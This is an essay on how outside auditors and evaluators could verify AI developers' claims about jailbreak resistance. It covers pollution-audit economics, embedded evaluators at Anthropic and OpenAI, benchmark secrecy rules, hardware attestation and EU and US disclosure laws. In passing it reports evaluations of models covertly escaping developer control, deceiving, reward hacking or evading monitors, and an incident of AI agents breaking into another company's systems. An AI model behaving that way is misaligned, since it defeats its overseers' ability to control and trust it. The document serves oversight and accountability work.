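This result is less certain than the one for false reports. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants in the old system, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The same plants had broken the rules before, which is good reason to think those readings were real.

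The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when it found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. More accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

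Under both systems, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year. The researchers saw signs that the dirtiest plants in the old system were especially likely not to file. Better auditors can't prevent selective reporting if a company can avoid the audit.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and the researchers expected some parts to fail on their own. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks.

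The evidence on the bonus for accuracy is weaker, because the bonus began only in the second year and the researchers did not randomise it. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but something else might have changed at the same time.

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also requires random assignment in its national rules, but leaves audit fees to separate guidelines. A scheme that uses only some parts of the original package might work less well, because nobody knows which parts were essential.

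The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They also warned that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### What safeguard testing could borrow

AI developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, which would pay testers the same amount whatever they found. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The fee would have to cover skilled work. An unusually cheap safeguard test should worry readers, as an unusually cheap pollution audit should, because the price may be too low to pay for proper testing.

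Random assignment would be harder, because it needs a large pool of qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while OpenAI used four private organisations to red-team GPT-5.6. Testers also need time to learn a developer's system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors face a similar problem. For instance, a tester could stay with one developer for three model releases, and the developer could not end the contract early.

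AI safeguard tests are also harder to re-check than pollution readings. A pollution re-check repeated the same measurement at the same place with the same method. If a second red team finds a jailbreak the first one missed, the first team may have been lenient, or the second may have been more skilled or luckier. A re-checker could repeat the first team's logged attacks on the same version and regrade a random fifth of the answers. This would catch false reports and poor grading, but not a team that made little effort to find jailbreaks.

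Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution to a similar problem, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An overseer could likewise have the developer weaken one safeguard in a private test version without telling the testers. If the testers missed the fault, the overseer would have reason to doubt their other results. A bonus for finding such faults would reward effort without paying testers to exaggerate small weaknesses in the real product.

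### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Financial auditors work with detailed accounting rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes most of these rules for US companies, and the securities regulator recognises and oversees them. Jailbreak testing has no comparable rules, and even the threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" varies.

The PCAOB tells practitioners not to accept attestation work if the criteria are so vague that competent people couldn't normally reach similar results. The rule applies to both reviews and examinations. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's safeguards were "robust enough for a general release" would probably be too vague to attest to under this rule.

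More precise criteria could still be too easy to meet. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that wants to show its customers are satisfied. The company could count resolved complaints or returning customers, and either measure might be acceptable. A developer could similarly choose to report the average attack success rate instead of the rate for the best attack. An honest practitioner might confirm the average, but readers could still form too favourable a view of the safeguards.

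Some auditors have already faced a lack of criteria. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes the audits that the EU requires of very large online platforms, which follow an existing international standard for attestations. Audit firms handled questions about procedures well, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks. But there were hardly any criteria for how the platforms' algorithms should behave, so each firm had to write its own. The claim that the framework itself worked well should be treated with some caution, because Brown's company audits AI systems and lobbied for the EU to use this standard.

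Financial auditors also examine something more stable. Accounts involve estimates and can contain errors, but a new kind of fraud invented this year doesn't change last year's sales. A model can give different answers to the same request, and both its safeguards and the attacks on them keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

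A practitioner could already attest to some claims about how safeguards performed in the past. For Model X, the developer could claim that ten attackers spent 400 hours on the 1 March version, that none of their attacks met the 75% threshold, and that it published every registered measure. An accountant with technical help could check the logs, the version, the grading and the registered plan, and sign an opinion on that claim. The accountant could not determine from these records whether an eleventh attacker would have succeeded.

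## Independent assessment of AI safeguards in practice

An accountant could sign an opinion on the Model X test only if the developer gave someone access to check it. Several developers already give outsiders access, on very different terms. These arrangements can be compared by who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what access the evaluator gets, who controls publication, and whether the work covers jailbreaks. Much of the outside scrutiny that developers announced in autumn 2026 concerns how they use AI inside their own companies, so it will reveal little about whether a customer could jailbreak a model to get help building a weapon.

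### Government institutes and contracted red teams

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models with public funding, so neither depends on developers' fees. Testing for jailbreaks is central to the British institute's work, and it can publish its own findings, but it needs a developer's permission to test a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institutes as voluntary, and Anthropic let the British institute test Mythos 5 before release but not Mythos 5.1. Similar bodies in ten jurisdictions belong to an international network, which finished its first guide to good practice in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide may eventually make the members' results easier to compare.

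A developer that contracts a private red team chooses the team, pays it and decides how long it has to test. The team's results usually reach the public through the developer's system card. OpenAI says that it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation". A contracted team helps with this because it brings attacks that the developer's staff may not have thought of. It does less to reduce the conflict of interest, because the developer can hire a different team next time.

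### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, an outside evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic received the full 26-page account, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version.

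Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a much larger arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.

METR published two reports on 5 November, both about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was therefore willing to disagree publicly with its host. Neither report tested jailbreak resistance.

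Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming and testing model safeguards among the tasks in its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, so Accenture could lose a lot if the relationship goes badly.

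### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are quite different:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models covertly try to escape their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
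- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring systems again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

None of these tasks tests how well a released model withstands jailbreaks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments would focus on "alignment and safeguards", but OpenAI meant safeguards for models during training and internal use. Those mostly protect against misbehaving models rather than the human misuse that jailbreak tests examine.

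Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. Under these terms, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete version.

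Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz therefore argues that the programme breaks that promise, while welcoming the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but an evaluator that its client might buy has a conflict of interest even if it charges no fee.

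### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check the work of other departments, and they normally report to the board rather than to the managers they are checking. The developer hires them, pays them and decides whether anyone outside the company reads their findings, so they do badly on three of the five questions. Their advantage is that they have the access to compare every safeguard test the company ran with the ones in its system card, which an outside red team can't do. An internal audit can also continue all year at little extra cost, and an outside auditor could later check a sample of the work.

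The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Jailbreaks in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | The developer decides whether to let them in | Taxpayers | Often models before release, with some details of the safeguards | The institute, for its own reports | Yes |
| Contracted red teams | Developer | Developer | Whatever the contract allows | Mostly the developer | Yes |
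| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR relies on donors; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Close to an employee's | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Not in the November reports |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to an employee's, as planned | No settled standard | Yes |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Selected models, records and staff | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays | No |
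| Internal audit | Developer | Developer | Potentially everything | Developer | If the board asks for it |

No arrangement does well on all five. For jailbreaks, the AI Security Institute probably comes closest, because it attacks the safeguards itself, needs no fee and can publish. Its main weakness is that a developer can choose not to involve it. METR and OpenAI's assessors see much more of developers' internal work, but they mostly assess things other than jailbreaks.

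This gap might be fairly easy to close. An evaluator who already works on site at the company could also check the system card against the records of the company's jailbreak tests, including the unpublished ones. That would take far less time than a new red-teaming campaign.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge one system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. Auditors at AAL-3 assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

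Suppose the developer of Model X says that a red team found no universal jailbreak. An AAL-1 auditor might read the red team's report and try some attacks on the version the developer supplies. An AAL-2 auditor could also review internal test records and interview staff, and might discover an earlier red-teaming campaign that went badly. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the developer had prepared a better-protected version for the test or kept a second set of records.

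Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all highly capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The levels describe the audit, not the safeguards, so an AAL-4 audit could find with high confidence that a model is easy to jailbreak.

They also want an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit overseer, modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors should also be able to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company prefers, which would stop a developer from having an auditor verify a flattering average.

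### Proposed rules for embedded evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, sets out how embedded assessments should work. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and a developer that refuses a request should explain why. The assessment should run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Developers should name a senior employee who is accountable for responding, and publish which recommendations they intend to adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if other mechanisms failed.

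The early pilots were far more modest. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent six days on site investigating an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents had broken into another company's systems. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues focus on three areas of internal AI use: monitoring of agents, restrictions on what agents can do, and model alignment. They chose these partly because outsiders can hardly examine them without employee-like access. By the same reasoning, jailbreaks are a lower priority for embedded evaluators, because anybody with an account can attack a public model. But an account doesn't let an outsider see which tests the developer ran but didn't report, how its grader performed, or what it patched before the final round.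 Conflicts of interest are hardest to detect at these points.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed a shorter set of rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asks for at least the following:

1. Evaluators are independent. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
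2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited redactions, and can speak directly to the board.
4. Developers can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

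The current arrangements don't fully meet these conditions. Anthropic's $1 billion plan with Accenture is in some tension with the first, although the Forum objects to other business, not to payment for the evaluation. Transluce says its pilot at OpenAI falls short of the fifth. This is a little awkward because Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its Governance page, but it published the shortcomings and calls the pilot a first step.

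Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many Forum members share funders and staff with the AI industry. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard of December 2025. The standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

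The last gap may be the most serious, because it affects even evaluators who take no money. METR can assess Anthropic from the inside only as long as Anthropic gives it access. But Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". Shared funders and former employers are conflicts of interest, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold is some evidence against capture, though a single polite disagreement isn't conclusive.

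Official standards may follow. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to another workshop, on embedded evaluations.

### Redaction and delay

Developers have real reasons to want to read a report before it is published. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power or training. An evaluator who works on site will also come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. A separate reason to delay publication is that anyone can use a jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it.

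In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details it removed were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

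Redactions are not always so heavy. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. METR also saw the complete version of a risk report that Anthropic had published with redactions. METR (2026) assessed those redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons were convincing. An outsider who has read both versions can assess redactions in this way without revealing any secrets.

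Critics mostly accept that developers need some right to redact, but want firm limits on it. The AI Evaluator Forum would restrict redaction to a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and put a time limit on the process. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to retain editorial control and to state whether a redaction is material to their conclusions. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, partly meet these demands. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

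Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against employees being wrong or speaking loosely, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true but awkward remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI declines, which makes refusing less attractive and warns readers that something may be missing.

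The commercial argument is fairly weak for jailbreak tests. A competitor can't train a better model by learning that 3 of 80 attackers succeeded. A contract could let the evaluator publish such counts immediately, but let the developer withhold a description of the attack until it had fixed the fault, up to a set limit such as 90 days.

### How reviewers can check secret attacks

Some material has to stay secret for much longer, and MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has written rules for this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with public weights on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm, first stated plainly and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Disguising the requests raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

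The increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models. Given that average, it must have been close to zero for the five larger models taken together. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have learned to recognise the jailbreaks, as Grok 4.1 probably did, or failed to understand the disguised requests.

MLCommons divides its material into what anybody can read and what only authorised reviewers can see:

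| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific techniques, the disguised prompts and the code |
| Grading | The scoring rules and measured error rates | The grading models, their instructions and the thresholds |
| Results | An overall grade and change for each model; results by harm and by attack category for all models together | Each model's results by harm and by attack category |
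| Records | A description of the method | Prompts, answers, human labels and scores |

Reviewers can check the published figures without making the attacks public. A reviewer might draw 200 answers at random, regrade them, recalculate the totals from the stored scores, and publish a short statement on whether the grades and totals matched. Keeping the attacks secret also prevents developers from training their models on the test.

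Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by type of harm for a different reason. Their grader still made too many mistakes, and 24 requests per type were too few to give a proper margin of error. This is sensible, but it means a buyer can't find out which of the eight models is weakest on weapons. A company could refuse publication only if its model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and none did, so no developer removed a bad result.

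The rules are good, but there is little evidence so far that anybody has used them. Maple and colleagues mention one review of the attack code, by an MLCommons member. A review from outside the consortium would be more convincing, particularly because staff of Microsoft and Nvidia, which also develop AI models, helped write the paper. The benchmark also uses only single-message attacks of known types, so a good score is weak evidence of protection against skilled attackers who adapt.

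### Proof from trusted hardware and cryptography

A reviewer still has to trust that the stored records come from the model the developer named. Technical attestation can help by providing a computer-generated proof that a particular program ran on particular data.

One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A safeguard test could work like this:

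1. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator loads the encrypted attacks. Neither can see the other's files.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the model, the attacks and the testing program.
3. It runs the test and produces a score.
4. It signs the hashes and the score with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

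*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper, proposed running AI benchmarks in this way and described a working prototype that tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The approach suits a developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other, because it protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's attacks.

The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. It doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, whose products researchers have sometimes broken into. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle for a large model.

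Either method could prove that a given model scored 0% on a given set of attacks, but not that the attacks were any good or that the developer hadn't run ten tests and published the proof for the best one. A hash of the attack file has the same two limitations.

Customers may also use a different system from the one tested. A developer's safeguards may include classifiers on other machines and people who review accounts, and a hash of the model covers neither. To show that customers use the tested system, the developer would need to produce matching proofs from the computers that serve them. When OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute a wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5, comparing hashes might have revealed the mismatch before testing began, though someone would still have had to correct it.

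### Turning a claim into a statement an auditor could sign

Developers often report that nobody found a universal jailbreak in a large number of hours of testing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's stated claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo designed this approach for evaluating models that covertly work against their developers, but it also suits safeguard claims.

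An auditor couldn't sign the claim "no universal jailbreak was found in thousands of hours" as it stands, because it doesn't identify the system or the attackers and leaves every other term undefined. The table shows what each part of the claim would need to specify. All the details in the table are invented.

| Part of the claim | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "No universal jailbreak" | No single attack gets harmful help on 30 or more of 40 biology requests that the attackers have not seen | All the graded answers, the grader's error rates, and a sample that biologists have regraded |
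| "was found" | Covers the attackers' final attacks and anything else reported to the developer during the test | Attack logs, the developer's inboxes for bounties and complaints, interviews with attackers, and a signed letter from managers |
| "in thousands of hours" | Only hours of active work on the system count | Login records, compared with the attackers' timesheets |
| The system (missing) | Model Y, version 4.1, with its normal safeguards on and no changes during the test | Software records or technical attestation |
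| The attackers (missing) | Experienced red-teamers whom an outside laboratory chose, with ordinary customer access | Contracts and work histories |

The "was found" row would probably cause the most trouble. A bounty participant may sign up for six weeks but work for two evenings. Someone who finds a jailbreak may keep it if selling or using it is worth more than the reward. The auditor can only confirm what people reported, and the statement has to make that clear.

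If the evidence held up, the auditor could sign something like this:

> In our opinion, the following statement by the developer is correct in all material respects, judged by the criteria in the test plan the developer registered on 2 March: "From 9 March to 17 April, 80 experienced attackers spent 3,200 logged hours trying to bypass the biology safeguards of Model Y, version 4.1, through its public interface. Each submitted one final attack. No attack obtained harmful help on 30 or more of 40 unseen requests; the most successful obtained it on 11. With the same safeguards, the system refused 14 of 1,000 harmless biology questions. By 17 April, nobody had reported any other universal jailbreak of this version to us."

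The opinion would also list what it leaves out:

- other versions of the model, and other kinds of misuse;
- attackers with more time, more skill or inside knowledge;
- jailbreaks that somebody found and did not report;
- whether the safeguards are strong enough to justify releasing the model.

"In all material respects" means that any remaining errors are too small to change the conclusion, which the auditor can check here with arithmetic. The best attack worked on 11 of the 40 requests. If the grader missed a third of the real successes, the true number would be about 16 or 17, still far below 30. But if the best attack had worked on 24, the true number would be about 36 at the same error rate, and the auditor would have to get biologists to regrade the answers before signing.

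The auditor should also check whether the developer changed the safeguards during the test. Suppose an attacker found a universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours, the developer fixed it, and nobody found another in the remaining 2,200 hours. The developer could truthfully say that the final version had withstood 2,200 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but not 3,200. The auditor should insist that the developer also mention the first jailbreak.

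Even if all 80 attackers fail, up to about 4% of similar attackers could succeed within 40 hours, by the rule of three. The signed statement is still accurate because it describes only what happened in those six weeks. It would no longer apply once the developer replaced version 4.1 or changed its classifiers.

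## Legal duties to report and penalties for false claims

Signed opinions like the one on Model Y are voluntary, but the law requires large developers to disclose some information about their safeguards. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four allow penalties for false statements, but none explicitly requires a developer to publish an attack success rate or say how many jailbreaks it knows about.

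The table shows how the laws stood on 5 December 2026.

| Law | In force? | What the public sees about safeguards | Who checks | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, and enforceable since August 2026 | A summary, in some cases, from developers that follow the code of practice | The European Commission, plus outside evaluators under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
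| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No required audit; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

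### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks they find. But the Act does not specify which tests provide meaningful evidence, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*.

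A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail. It is optional, and developers can use other means to show that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most large American developers signed the code that summer, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, developers must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The developer makes the initial judgment in both cases, so the exceptions could weaken the duty unless the Commission examines how developers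 use them. When evaluators take part, they should get adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. They send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Officials may therefore learn far more than customers do.

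The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer for, among other things, intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request. This rule covers what a developer tells the Commission, not every claim in a system card. Because it includes incomplete information, a developer that left out its bad results could be fined even if every number it supplied was correct.

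### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise, in a system card or elsewhere, its assessments of those risks, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

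Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the bill "very light-touch" and reports that amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

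The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check these statements. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but it doesn't have to use any. The final law omits a section on independent audits that Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) lists in an earlier draft of the bill.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some claims about jailbreaks. It covers expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. But it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer that exaggerated how well its model resists jailbreaks by human hackers might therefore escape this part of the ban, although a separate ban on false statements about following its own framework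 could still apply.

Developers don't have to report a jailbreak just because someone found one. In all three states, a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm or a model that dangerously deceives its own developer. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it would not normally qualify.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same publication duties, definitions and good-faith exception as California's law. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules and consider requiring developers to publish more. It could ask for details missing from many system cards,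 such as the number of attempts per request.

### The Illinois audit

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315, signed on 6 July, as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Akerman, a law firm, argues that California and New York still lack a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks, and that the Illinois audit is meant to provide one.

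The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It sets no later start date for the ban on false statements or the duty to publish a report with each new model, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

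The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these rules for the audit:

- The developer hires the auditor every year and may pay it, but payment can't depend on the results.
- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor needs proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the safety of advanced models.
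- The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and take no copies.
- The auditor's report must cover compliance, any material deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

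These rules prevent some obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The Act does not define "financial interest", limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, or expressly stop auditors from selling the developer other services. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may fill some of these gaps.

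The audit examines whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its safeguards are strong. A developer that committed to only a weak test in its framework could run that test, report it accurately and pass the audit while its model remained easy to jailbreak. But the section that the auditor has to check also bans false and misleading statements, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the internal records behind a system card, including unpublished tests.

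### How much the fines could deter

In the earlier invented example, a developer earned $30 million by exaggerating. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught, although an attorney general might treat several statements as separate violations, which could raise the total. The state fines could still deter exaggeration indirectly, because the developer might lose customers after a public lawsuit.

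The EU's maximum fine is much higher for a large company. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so an exaggeration worth €30 million would stop being profitable if the chance of a full fine exceeded 5%. But regulators don't always impose the maximum, and the fine would apply only if the developer had also misled the Commission or broken another of the Act's rules.

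Ordinary customers can't sue under the Illinois or New York laws. California's law doesn't expressly bar such suits, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Customers, investors and regulators may still be able to use older laws, because all three state laws leave other legal duties in place.

### Deceptive claims about AI products

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can therefore challenge a robustness claim because the developer had too little evidence for it, without having to jailbreak the model to show that the claim is false.

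In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. IntelliVision had claimed that a photo or video could not fool its system, but the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them.

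The settlement prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting how well its software detects spoofing. Before making claims about effectiveness, the company must have competent and reliable testing, done objectively by qualified people using generally accepted methods, and must document the results. The FTC did not fine IntelliVision. It generally can't impose a fine for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek one if a company later breaks a settlement order.

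Three months earlier, the Texas attorney general had settled a case with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed either to explain in its marketing how it defined and calculated such figures or to have an independent auditor assess the product's performance.

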